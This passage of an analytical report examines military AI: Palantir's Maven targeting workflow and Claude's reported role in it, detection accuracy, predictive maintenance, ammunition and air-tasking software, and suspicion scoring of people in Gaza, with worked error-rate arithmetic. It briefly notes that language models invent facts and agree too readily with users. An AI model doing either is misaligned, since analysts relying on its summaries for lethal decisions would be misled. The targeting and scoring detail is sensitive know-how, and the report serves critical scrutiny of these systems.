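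The commander chose launchers as a class, and the model detected this one in the imagery. An analyst then confirmed it and nominated it as a candidate, and an officer approved it as a target. In the everyday sense of the word, selection comes closest to happening when the analyst turns a yellow box into a card, because that is the last step that plainly depends on someone looking at the image itself. Everyone after that can work from the record, although the software lets them open the images at every stage. An approving officer who does so and questions what they show takes back part of the choice.

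Manson's reporting suggests that humans now do less of the work. The people building Maven told her that humans were involved at six points in their decision cycle. With Maven, computers replace the human at three of those points, and at a fourth the human only supervises. A commander still makes the final decision to strike. These figures date from 2023 and 2024, so more of the cycle may be automated now.

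### One approval from sensor to weapon

The separate steps can also become one. After conversations with Palantir in May 2026, the Janes reporter Rozouvan described a set-up in which an operator approves a target and the system completes the connection between sensor and weapon (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet.

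A Palantir representative gave the example of a message sent over Link 16, a military data link, straight to an aircraft's fire control computer. The pilot would only have to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Two people act in this example, a soldier with a tablet and the pilot. The pilot is in much the same position as the F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's account, but relies on the soldier and whatever the software put on the tablet's screen, rather than on planners, vetting and a validation board.

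The arrangement still counts as having a human in the loop, but it removes delays that gave people time to raise questions. When approving a target, choosing a weapon and ordering fire were separate tasks in separate systems, moving between them was slow and tedious, but it gave several people a reason to look at the target. The Janes account does not establish that any force has used the single-approval version in combat. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the XVIII Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, expects practice to move in that direction. According to Kraus, he agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

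### What language models add

Maven uses computer vision for the narrow task of analysing images, and large language models to let users ask questions about the rest of the data in the system. CSIS describes several tools that Palantir has built on these models. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build functions that call a language model. Another tool helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, a slow process that involves many policy documents.

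The models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft courses of action, Sean Batir told Manson. Batir is a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces the system's computer vision models. An analyst might ask which vehicles have visited the warehouse every night this week, and then ask for three ways to interrupt the deliveries.

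This kind of output is harder to check than a yellow box. An analyst can look at the picture in a box and see whether it contains a launcher. A pattern drawn from 4,000 detections has no single picture to look at, so checking it properly would mean redoing much of the work. The user sees a paragraph of text and perhaps some links to sources, and the paragraph may read just as well if the model has left out the detections that do not fit. Manson says the US military knows that language models can invent facts and agree too readily with their users, but does not yet have sufficient fixes.

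An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. That fits Manson's estimate of a fivefold rise in daily targets, but the official's claim comes from a single source, with no published method.

#### Did Claude propose targets in Iran?

Maven's language model, at least until 2026, was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace after a dispute over limits on its use. Reports differ on what Claude did in the campaign against Iran. The Washington Post, quoted by Reece (2026), cited two people who said that Maven, "powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Klare likewise writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list and rank targets.

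Central Command and Manson both describe a more limited role for AI than the Post does. A Central Command spokesperson, quoted in Jewish World Review, said that AI generates "points of interest" that help analysts narrow down what they need to focus on. Manson told Bateman that the language models are speeding up the processes around a quick decision, not finding the targets through computer vision. Defense One (2026) argues that understanding Claude's role requires seeing where it fits in the larger system, and warns that the push for speed could overwhelm planners' ability to validate the data.

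These accounts may be compatible. The Post's sources were talking about Maven and Claude together, so computer vision and older intelligence could have supplied the locations while Claude sorted and described them. In that case, Claude would not have found any of the targets, but its sorting may still have influenced which ones were hit, because targets near the top of a long list are more likely to be bombed.

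The phrase "points of interest" alone does not show that people, rather than the software, proposed targets. In 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the results to Ukraine as "points of interest". Kraus explains that the packages often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location, and that the Americans chose the name to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia directly. They shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Manson says the aim was to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. A point of interest in Ukraine could therefore effectively be a proposed target, though Central Command may use the phrase more loosely today.

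### How often the labels are right

The published accuracy figures are old and differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into its combat trials. Kraus, relying on Manson's book, says that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Different footage or counting methods could explain the gap.

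In the best-known comparison, published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts with the XVIII Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. In bad conditions Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The training data was weighted heavily towards deserts, and this had already caused problems in Ukraine. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, says the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images. The team started with more than 1,500 algorithms and ended up using about two dozen in Ukraine.

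A single percentage also mixes up two kinds of mistake. If Maven misses a tank, the force loses a chance to hit it, but if it labels a tractor as a tank, someone may die unless a reviewer notices the false positive. If, hypothetically, 400 of every 1,000 boxes were wrong and reviewers caught 84 per cent of those, 64 wrong labels would go forward. Other intelligence might expose some of them later. But the snow that makes the model less accurate also makes the analyst's job harder, so both may well fail on the same images.

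None of these figures cover what a correctly labelled building is used for. A model can correctly identify a walled compound without detecting that the army moved out years ago.

The 2024 numbers are too old to be used to judge the models of late 2026. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven's performance has improved dramatically, but gives no new rate. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander at the time, gave the system a "C". Officials have released little since the Bloomberg report that is more informative than that grade.

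### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim that 20 people with Maven can do the targeting work of 2,000 comes from Probasco, who studied the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The XVIII Airborne Corps used this series of exercises to develop the software with its makers. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one exercise. Participants practised finding possible targets, filtering out unlawful ones, ranking the rest, assigning them to units and firing. They began with simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. The benchmark was the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US history.

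Probasco reports that the corps matched that cell's "performance", but she doesn't define the word. She seems to mean speed and throughput, since the corps's commander judged progress by targeting efficiency. She gives no error rate for either group. The corps was also working with practice targets, where a mistake kills nobody, while the 2003 cell was working in a real war.

The headcounts may not cover the same jobs either. She writes that the corps had roughly 20 people "in its targeting cell", whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. The second phrase seems to include supporting staff elsewhere. If so, a fair count for Maven would have to include some of the people behind the software. At least 21 companies took part, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. The gain is still real, because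 collecting images from several systems and retyping coordinates took a lot of people, and software does it better.

A second figure suggests a smaller saving than the hundred to one in Probasco's comparison. Hvylya, relaying The Economist, reports that Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, cited a classified study in which staff planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower. Both figures could be true, because planning a whole war is a different task from hitting urgent targets, but the lower one is probably the better starting point for estimating what a large headquarters would save.

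Army leaders want to go further and have units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Cogbill has said that the corps can go from target to firing unit in under a minute, according to C4ISRNet, so the data can move fast enough to keep that pace. But for the launcher under the trees, which nobody has studied beforehand, someone would also have to look at the image, check the surroundings and decide whether to strike within those 72 seconds.

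### Ukraine's Delta and NATO's Maven

Ukraine's own system, Delta, began with a volunteer drone reconnaissance group called Aerorozvidka before the defence ministry took it over. It puts drone video, satellite images and reports from troops and civilians on a live map that soldiers can open in a web browser. Delta was built to help scattered units share what they already knew, rather than to label video for analysts as Project Maven was. Much of its information comes from people who have seen the enemy vehicle or are flying a drone above it, so a person has usually found the target before the software handles it. The software mainly gets that information quickly to someone who can act on it. That is changing as Ukraine adds computer vision to label equipment in drone footage, and the more Delta relies on those labels, the more its users will face the same problem as Maven's users.

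Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that NATO bought Maven without a competition and completed the purchase in six months, one of the fastest in its history, with first use expected in May 2025. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), published by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes Maven as the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting and recounts how staff trained that August to use it in the exercises they run. Users can set the platform's stages and approvals to suit their own rules, so NATO does not have to approve targets the way the American military does. Palantir representatives told Janes that some European militaries are further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically.

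## Maintenance, supply and air planning

Human Rights Watch's main concern does not include logistics and maintenance, where supporters of the software expect some of the largest gains. Both positions assume that a military can keep these uses separate from targeting. That assumption is safest for equipment maintenance, weaker for ammunition supply, and mostly fails for the daily planning of air strikes.

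### How software predicts a breakdown

Mechanics can wait for a part to break, replace it on a fixed schedule, or try to replace it shortly before it fails. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, illustrates these options with a tyre. A driver who runs it until it bursts may also damage the suspension. Changing it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition, will often waste a good tyre. Predictive maintenance combines sensor readings with the history of similar tyres to estimate when this one needs changing.

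The US Air Force uses two methods to predict aircraft maintenance needs, one based on records of past failures and the other on data from sensors on the aircraft, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA*. The page describes the service's official software for this, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the service has records of 1,000 hydraulic pumps, of which 500 were still working at 2,000 flight hours, and that 40 of those 500 failed before 2,050 hours. A pump that has just reached 2,000 hours therefore has a chance of about 40 in 500, or 8 per cent, of failing in its next 50. In general, if S(t) is the share of pumps that survive to age t, the chance of failure in the next h hours is [S(t) − S(t + h)] ÷ S(t). With machine learning, the estimate can also depend on factors such as the climate at the base or the kind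 of flying the aircraft does. Mechanics remove some pumps that still work, and an analyst who counts those as failures will underestimate how reliable the pumps are.

Sensor data can show that a particular pump is wearing faster than expected for its age. Air Force Times' *It ain’t broke, but still fix it* explains that algorithms use data from instruments already on the aircraft to estimate how far a component has degraded, and mechanics get an alert when the estimate passes a limit. Analysts can also use the rate of wear to estimate the component's remaining useful life. If a pump's vibration is at 4 units and rises by 0.02 units per flight hour, and such pumps tend to fail at about 6, the pump has roughly 100 hours left. A careful analyst would give a range, since wear can speed up and pumps do not all fail at the same reading.

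Someone then has to decide whether to act. The pump has an 8 per cent chance of failing in the next 50 flight hours. Suppose an unplanned failure would cost $400,000 in lost flights, further damage and flying mechanics to a distant base, while early replacement would cost $25,000. The expected loss from leaving the pump in place is 0.08 × $400,000, or $32,000, which is more than the cost of replacement, so the mechanics should replace it. With these costs, early replacement is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above $25,000 ÷ $400,000, or 6.25 per cent.

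In April 2018 a KC-135 tanker sat for five days in Rota, Spain, because the base had no spare for a failed hydraulic pump. Federal News Network's *Air Force has high hopes AI can boost aircraft readiness* reports that the same pump caused the same trouble about two dozen times in four years. The Air Force put the total cost of the downtime at $6.6 million, or roughly $275,000 each time.

This calculation leaves out several factors. The 8 per cent rests on only 40 failures, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 10 per cent, and the bottom of that range is below break-even. A move from Alaska to the Gulf could shift it further. But waiting rarely saves the whole $25,000, because the pump will need replacing eventually, which argues for acting at a probability below 6.25 per cent. If the base has one spare and a pump on another aircraft has a 15 per cent chance of failing, the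 spare should probably go to that aircraft. The new pump might also be faulty, or a tired mechanic might fit it badly. Dollars are a poor measure of a crew's lives or, in wartime, of the mission an aircraft misses while in the hangar.

A correct calculation can still look wrong to mechanics, because about 92 of every 100 pumps they replace at this level of risk would have lasted the next 50 hours.

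### What the maintenance programmes achieved

The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining weapon systems. It first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002, and twenty years later GAO collected the best results the services could show.

| Equipment | Result the service reported |
|---|---|
| Army Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million in costs avoided over six years; parts costs down 16 per cent |
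| Army Chinook helicopters | $24 million in costs avoided; parts costs down 23 per cent |
| About 2,500 Army wheeled vehicles | $24 million in costs avoided over six years |
| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | After 18 months, 32 per cent less downtime and 6 per cent more availability |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | An estimated 29 emergency landings avoided; $100 million in costs avoided over five years |
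| Eight Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft | 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance and $1.2 million in costs avoided in under two years |
| Ten Air Force B-1 bombers | $5 million saved in two years |

Most of these figures are estimates of costs that were never incurred. For example, sensors on an Apache attack helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within a few hours. The head of the Army's aviation and missile command said the warning may have saved two lives and the aircraft. That is a good reason to fit sensors, but nobody can know what would have happened if the crew had kept flying. Some of the gains are also small, since 84 hours on the C-5s is little more than five hours per aircraft a year.

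The Navy has a stronger case with its F/A-18 fighters and related jets, because it can count events that did happen. "Physiological episodes", in which a lack of oxygen or a change in cabin pressure impairs pilots in flight, rose from 13 in fiscal 2010 to 165 in fiscal 2017. The Navy says episodes fell by about 80 per cent after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019. It made other changes too, so a before-and-after count cannot show how much the tool contributed, but a drop of that size is hard to dismiss.

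Army officials told GAO that they did not have enough historical data to show cause and effect. GAO also found that none of the services regularly replaced parts based on forecasts. It made 16 recommendations and had closed nine by January 2026, mostly because the services had put someone in charge and written a plan. Six of the seven still open are for a service to set measures of success or monitor its results. The Army expected to work on its measures in 2027, 25 years after the first policy.

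The latest reports describe many new tools and few results. The Air Force is expanding its programme from seven aircraft types to 16 (AviationPros, *How the United States Air Force is Integrating RFID and CBM+*). Yet officials told reporters in the summer that most of the service's efforts to use AI in maintenance and supply were still experiments or market research (DefenseScoop, *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*, 2026). The service already uses predictive tools on the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and it is testing tools that identify which parts are likeliest to ground an F-16. John Sneden, who runs its engine programmes, said such tools are typically in use where a military engine resembles a commercial one (McDonald, *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts*, 2026). Airlines have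 already used the tools on similar engines. One airline told GAO that more than 95 per cent of its predictive alerts proved valid, but no military service has published a comparable rate.

The Marine Corps made predictive maintenance and aviation supply two of the main AI projects in its 2026 aviation plan, though it was still building the algorithms in April (DefenseScoop, 2026). By October it was giving an AI tool to squadrons that fly the Osprey, an aircraft whose falling readiness had drawn scrutiny from lawmakers, according to *Marine Corps Osprey squadrons get AI tool to boost readiness rates* (Seck, 2026). Roza (2026) writes in *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance* that a system those airmen developed could save billions of dollars. The Air Force will need the missing measures to find out whether that forecast comes true.

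Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force's New Sustainment Plan* calls service-wide readiness rates "stubbornly low", and GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) finds that delays at the Air Force's three maintenance depots have grown considerably since fiscal 2019. These results are not a fair test of fault-prediction algorithms, because an aircraft can sit idle for lack of a part or a mechanic even if software predicted the fault perfectly, but they do limit how much anyone can claim for the algorithms so far.

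### Why the services were slow to adopt it

Mechanics can act on a failure forecast only if they have the replacement part. When GAO's auditors visited, the Air Force had no extra spares for predictive maintenance on the KC-135. Predictive maintenance also raises demand for parts at first, because a unit requests the new part before it hands in the old one for overhaul. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Challenges to Aircraft Readiness* reports that the service's 2026 budget dedicated nearly $2 billion to initial spares and repairs.

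Mechanics are scarce too. The four services had about 29,000 fewer uniformed maintainers in 2021 than in 2007, and those who remain have to repair broken aircraft before they can work on ones that might fail. If prediction worked, units could lose more maintainers, because the services tie staff numbers to maintenance hours. GAO reports that the services made temporary exceptions so that units could use the hours they saved to reduce backlogs.

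Collecting the data is difficult. Some Army units lacked enough portable computers to download readings from their vehicles. The Navy went from one sensor reading an hour to one a second, but its ships have limited bandwidth for sending the readings ashore. In January 2026, the Air Force was still testing a digital replacement for its error-prone paper maintenance forms (Hardin, 2026, *Rapid Sustainment Office demonstrates new digital binder application for reducing aircraft maintenance*). Brigadier General William Ottati, who oversees the Air Force's transport and tanker programmes, told DefenseScoop that he asks vendors where their data come from, because "If you're using bad data, you're going to get bad answers."

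Maintainers also doubted the predictions, sometimes rightly. In the Navy's first shipboard trial, on the destroyer USS *Mason*, the crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The consequences were mild enough for the Navy to correct the algorithms, coach the sailors and run a second trial, in which the sailors acted on more of the prompts.

### Ammunition for artillery

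Demand for shells is harder to forecast than demand for pumps because it depends on what the enemy does and what the commander decides to shoot at. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose forecasting shell demand as the first of two case studies. The system they describe is still a proposal.

Supplying artillery ammunition today takes four steps. Staff forecast how much the guns will need from the pace of operations, the planned targets and the state of the enemy. Each artillery unit submits a logistics status report listing what it has, what it has fired and what it expects to need over the next one to three days. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff then check the figures, find out where ammunition is available and write an order by hand. Finally, they plan the deliveries by finding trucks, choosing routes and agreeing passage with every commander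 whose area a convoy will cross. Much of this happens by phone, email and chat.

The proposed software would keep an up-to-date draft order ready for a commander to review and send. Suppose, again with invented figures, that battery A has 120 shells and needs 200 for the missions planned over the next two days, while battery B has 300 and needs only 100. The software would show that A is 80 short and offer options, such as trucks from a depot six hours away or a transfer from B, which has 200 to spare. If planners then gave A another target that needed 60 shells, the shortfall would grow to 140 and the software would update the draft order automatically.

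That requires four kinds of nearly live information: forecast demand; each unit's stocks and recent firing; stocks at depots and in transit; and the trucks, crews, escorts and roads available to move them. Maven already holds much of the information on forecast demand, because it contains both current targets and those still in development. The rest is scattered among transport companies, depots and gun units, in spreadsheets laid out differently by each unit, PowerPoint slides, notebooks and people's heads. At almost every command the two researchers visited or spoke with, someone joked about how heavily the military relies on Microsoft Office.

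They therefore regard access to data, rather than software, as the main obstacle. Parcel companies solve similar delivery problems every day, but they know where their vans are. In the example, if B fired 200 shells overnight and its spreadsheet still showed yesterday's stock, the software would recommend sending A shells that B could no longer spare.

Units have understandable reasons not to share their data. Others may misread the figures or find mistakes in them, and a squadron or truck company often regards the data as its own administrative records. The Pentagon ordered common data standards about twenty years ago and has repeated the message several times since, most recently in a memo from Defense Secretary Hegseth in January 2026. Headquarters now share intelligence and the locations of friendly units in near-real time, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found little such progress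 on ammunition stocks, truck drivers or spare parts.

Military supply differs from parcel delivery in ways that better data would not change. Parcel companies don't have to deliver under attack, and their customers say what they want in advance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concede that UPS does not deliver off-road or in contested areas, and point to Army research on planning routes there. They expect the software to produce a delivery plan in minutes, but no trial supports this. They also hope that 20 people could again do the work of 2,000, but they are extrapolating from targeting.

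The proposal favors building the ammunition tool as an extension of Maven, which raises the question of whether supply can stay separate from targeting. The supply forecast would be based on the list of planned targets, and plans for future fire would take ammunition stocks into account. This would help an artillery commander, who should know whether the shells for tomorrow's targets will arrive. It would also put the logistics software inside the targeting platform, so a rule that restricted one and exempted the other would need to specify where the boundary lies in the shared system.

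### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The second case study covers how each day's flights are planned, a process that follows a 72-hour timetable dating from the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two CSET researchers saw General Tommy Franks, who led the campaign, repeatedly frustrated by having to wait three or four days to hit a few dozen targets that had become urgent.

Air planning is slow because planners must find a weapon for each target, an aircraft that can carry it through the enemy's defences, and a crew qualified to use it. Many missions also need escorts, jamming aircraft, rescue teams and tankers, and a change to any of these can disrupt the rest. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco identify where software could help.

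| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What the proposed software would do | Effect on targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Nothing in this proposal | The commander sets priorities |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Keep all target data in one place and produce lists and slides | Shapes the ranked target list |
| Matching weapons to targets | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Gather facts about weapons, aircraft and crews for planners | Affects which weapons planners consider |
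| Allocation | 48 to 18, together with weapon matching | Draft the schedule of aircraft and weapons | Affects which targets are attacked that day |
| Orders | 18 to 12 | Write the detailed orders | None, if the orders match the plan |

The flying day and the assessment of results follow, and the proposal leaves them to existing tools such as Maven.

#### Nominating targets

The second stage of the case study in *Beyond Targeting* is targeting, and its product is the day's ranked list of targets. The researchers expect the software to save as much labour there as Maven did for the artillery. They also expect it to help protect civilians. Headquarters now keep separate copies of the target list, partly because classification rules prevent them from all editing the same file. If new intelligence moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's copy may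 still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single live list would remove that danger, but any mistake in it would reach every headquarters, and there would be no second copy to check it against.

#### Matching weapons and crews

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably choose the weapon for each target and plan the mission in detail. They would leave those tasks to experienced people and use software to collect the facts those people need. In their example, a target requires four long-range cruise missiles, and the software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two F-35s that can each carry two of the missiles. Unless the database includes the pilots' individual qualifications, the software cannot determine whether either pilot may fire that missile, and someone has to call the squadron.

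Substituting one weapon for another can raise legal as well as logistical questions. Planners often get late requests for substitutions, and the researchers list crew qualifications among the things to check. If the substitute has a larger blast, the estimate of civilian harm will also be out of date. Software that suggests a substitute because it is in stock should send the target back for a new estimate.

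#### Allocating aircraft

The researchers call AI tools "ideally suited" to allocation, the task that looks most like parcel delivery. Weapons are the packages, bases are the warehouses and targets are the addresses. Unlike a parcel company, which must eventually deliver every package, planners expect to leave some targets without an aircraft.

Suppose two aircraft are available. The first target on the commander's list is a fuel depot, which is worth 10 points and needs both aircraft. The second and third are radar sites, which are worth 6 points each and need one aircraft each. A planner who works down the list sends both aircraft to the depot. A program that maximises total points sends one to each radar site, because that scores 12 rather than 10. Either plan could be sensible, but whoever wrote the scoring rule has affected which targets the force attacks, perhaps without having seen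 the list. A commander who sees only the finished schedule may not notice that the top target was left out.

The same thing would happen more often with late changes, where the researchers see one of the greatest benefits. The target list locks 36 hours before the flying day, and adding a target after that means pulling aircraft from other missions, which affects the whole plan. Software could work through those effects and present options, each of which would in practice be a proposal about which existing targets to drop.

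They estimate that allocation now takes 12 to 18 hours and might take a few hours with software, including time for review. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, although a 2024 Air Force manual shows much the same timetable. The estimate for software is not based on a trial. The Air Force has newer planning tools, but as far as the researchers could establish, only one, a cloud-based suite called KRADOS, works with live data in its operations centres.

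#### Writing the orders

The last stage before flying is the most clerical. The orders list call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling times and the fuel each aircraft will receive, in rigid formats meant for machines to read. People are slow at writing them and make errors, and computers are good at it. The researchers would use language models only for narrow tasks where they are less likely to invent content, such as preparing versions of the orders that partner countries may see. A wrong frequency or refuelling time could still endanger a crew, but the crew has a good chance of noticing it.

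### Which errors come to light

Mistakes in maintenance and supply are usually easy to detect. The force can see whether a pump failed or a truck arrived, and a pilot will report a tanker missing from the meeting point. The force also owns the equipment and can inspect it afterwards. According to the DefenseScoop report on the Marine Corps, a supplier traditionally puts a broken part on a test bench to confirm the fault. The same bench could show whether a part that software flagged as worn really was. A large fleet produces thousands of such results a year, so developers can compare their predictions with what happened. In the worked example, a false alarm costs $25,000.

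Targeting offers far fewer chances to find and correct errors. If software wrongly labels a building as a command post and a bomb destroys it, the evidence of the error may be buried under rubble on ground the attacker does not control. The enemy also hides and deceives, so a method that worked last month may stop working. And unlike the sailors on the *Mason*, who rejected the prompt, the people harmed by a false alarm in targeting have no way to do so.

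Non-targeting software is harder to correct when its errors remove an option before anyone considers it. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center advertises predictive maintenance for choosing the most reliable aircraft during mission planning. Suppose the software wrongly marks six bombers as likely to break down. Planners leave them out of the mission, so no flight reveals the error, and the plan omits any target that only those six could have reached. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of a related habit of not double-checking information because staff assume the system has already done it.

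Ammunition forecasts can have the same effect with more serious results. Suppose the software predicts little need for guided shells in one sector, so the trucks bring mostly unguided ones. Two days later, a rocket launcher appears beside an occupied apartment block. With a guided shell, the battery might have hit it while keeping the risk to residents within legal limits. Without one, the commander must let the launcher go or consider an unguided shell, which may be unlawful there. A later inquiry would probably examine that decision and the intelligence behind it, but would have less reason to examine the delivery schedule from two days earlier.

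The forecast would then look right in the records, because the sector did use few guided shells. Unless staff also log the missions they gave up for lack of the right ammunition, developers will train the next forecasting model on data from a shortage that the earlier forecast helped cause.

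## Predicting adversary behaviour and scoring people as targets

A forecast about an adversary may identify people to attack. A forecast of shell demand does not, though a wrong one can narrow a commander's choices. Software that makes predictions about an adversary ranges from programs that flag unusual traffic at a depot to one that gives a man in Gaza City a suspicion score, after which a second program sends an alert when his phone reaches his home.

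One way to tell whether a predictive score selected a target is to ask what would have happened if the score had been different. If a lower score would have kept a man off the strike list, and there was no other evidence against him, then the score selected him, regardless of who signed the order. The score only helped analysts decide whom to investigate if they would have reached the same conclusion from other evidence, such as an informant's report and a captured document.

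### From unusual traffic to a suspicion score

Developers test a predictive model against ground truth, meaning cases where they know the right answer. Few such cases exist for an enemy who hides.

Anomaly detection, the least specific method, flags departures from normal activity. Software learns from months of records what is usual at a site, then scores each new observation by how far it differs from that. Suppose a depot averages 20 trucks a night with a standard deviation of 4, and 34 arrive tonight. That is 3.5 standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve happens about once in 4,300 nights. An agency watching 1,000 such depots would still get an alarm of this size roughly every four nights, even if the enemy did nothing unusual. In practice it would get more, because harvests and holidays produce busier nights than a bell curve predicts. The records seldom show what earlier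 peaks meant, because nobody noted what the trucks were carrying.

Attack warning systems estimate the chance of a particular event, such as rocket fire from one district in the next six hours. Developers train them on what sensors picked up before earlier attacks, but there are few such attacks, and the enemy may change its habits after each one. Acting on a warning also makes it harder to tell whether the warning was right. If a patrol goes out and no attack comes, the model may have been wrong or the patrol may have scared the attackers off. Press reports from 2021, collected by Nadibaidze and colleagues, describe an Israeli system called Alchemist that alerted troops to possible attacks by Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad on a tablet carried by every unit commander in the field. Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 took Israel by surprise. A warning becomes part of target selection when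 a commander uses it to bomb the most likely launch site rather than to move soldiers under cover.

Pattern-of-life analysis uses location records, drone video and intercepted calls to estimate where a person, phone or vehicle usually is at a given hour. Confirmed data on where people were is scarce because sensors often follow a device, and people change phones in an emergency. Human Rights Watch (2024) adds that cell tower triangulation gives only an approximate position. Analysts usually compile a man's timetable after someone has decided that he matters, so the method mostly affects when and where a strike happens and who is beside him.

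The same data can influence strikes without being used to select targets. In October 2023 the Israeli military tracked more than a million phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. Its map divided the territory into 620 blocks and coloured each by how many residents had left. Officers told journalists that the map helped forces decide what they could do in a block and which weapons to use. Israel had cut the electricity lines, so a block full of people whose phones had run out of power could look empty. Human Rights Watch later found what seemed to be related data in the code of the military's evacuation website, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census, though it could not confirm how the military used them.

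Network analysis maps who is in contact with whom and ranks people by their position. One measure counts a person's links, and another counts how often they lie on the shortest path between two other people, which is useful for finding couriers. Nadibaidze and colleagues list an American system, Skynet, that analysed patterns in data to identify couriers for terrorist organisations. Call records and chat groups show that two people are in touch but not why, so a pharmacist or reporter who speaks to thirty fighters a month may rank as high as a courier. There are few confirmed couriers to train a model on, and those an agency has caught may have been the careless ones, in which case the model learns to find careless couriers.

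Scoring people by their resemblance to existing suspects extends the search to a whole population. The data science and AI chief of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, gave a presentation in February 2023 on a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with a list of people the military already suspects and a far larger group it has not classified. The algorithm looks for features that are more common among the suspects than in the larger group, then scores everyone in that group by those features. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, suggested features such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Once the war had displaced nearly everyone in Gaza, much of the population had changed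 address frequently.

The model directly estimates the chance that someone with a given profile is already on the list. Developers have to convert that into the chance that the person is a fighter. If the list is a random sample of all fighters and contains a share *c* of them, the conversion is

P(fighter) = P(listed) ÷ *c*

Suppose a person with a given profile has a 10 per cent chance of being on the military's list of fighters. That person has a 40 per cent chance of being a fighter if the military has listed a quarter of all fighters, and a 20 per cent chance if it has listed half. The military cannot be sure what share it has listed, because it does not know how many fighters there are. The list is not a random sample either, since it over-represents people who are easy to monitor. It may also include people who never fought, and the model will then give high scores to people like them.

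### One million adults and 20,000 fighters

Even a good model makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose a territory has one million adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters and the rest are civilians. At a strict threshold, the model flags 90 per cent of the fighters (18,000 people) and 1 per cent of the civilians (9,800). At a looser threshold, it flags 95 per cent of the fighters (19,000) and 3 per cent of the civilians (29,400).

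| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,800 | 29,400 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | About 35 per cent | About 61 per cent |
| Share of all adults classified correctly | 98.8 per cent | 97.0 per cent |

There are many errors because civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, so 1 per cent of the civilians is a large number. A vendor could truthfully call the strict version 98.8 per cent accurate, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate.

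Loosening the threshold finds another 1,000 fighters and flags another 19,600 civilians, so about 95 per cent of the added names are wrong. The share of wrong flags can also rise without any change to the threshold. If the war halves the number of fighters and the model's two rates stay the same, the strict version flags 9,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so more than half its flags are wrong, which a test from the first month would not show.

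### Who sets the threshold

Engineers can plot how many fighters a scoring system misses against how many civilians it flags, but the plot does not determine which cutoff score to use. Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, writes that Israeli officers set the score above which a person could become a target.

The break-even calculation for replacing a hydraulic pump works here too, with lives in place of dollars. Let W be the weight an officer gives to wrongly killing a civilian, and M the weight given to letting a fighter go. If *p* is the chance that the person is a fighter, the officer would favour a strike when *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × W, or

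*p* > W ÷ (W + M)

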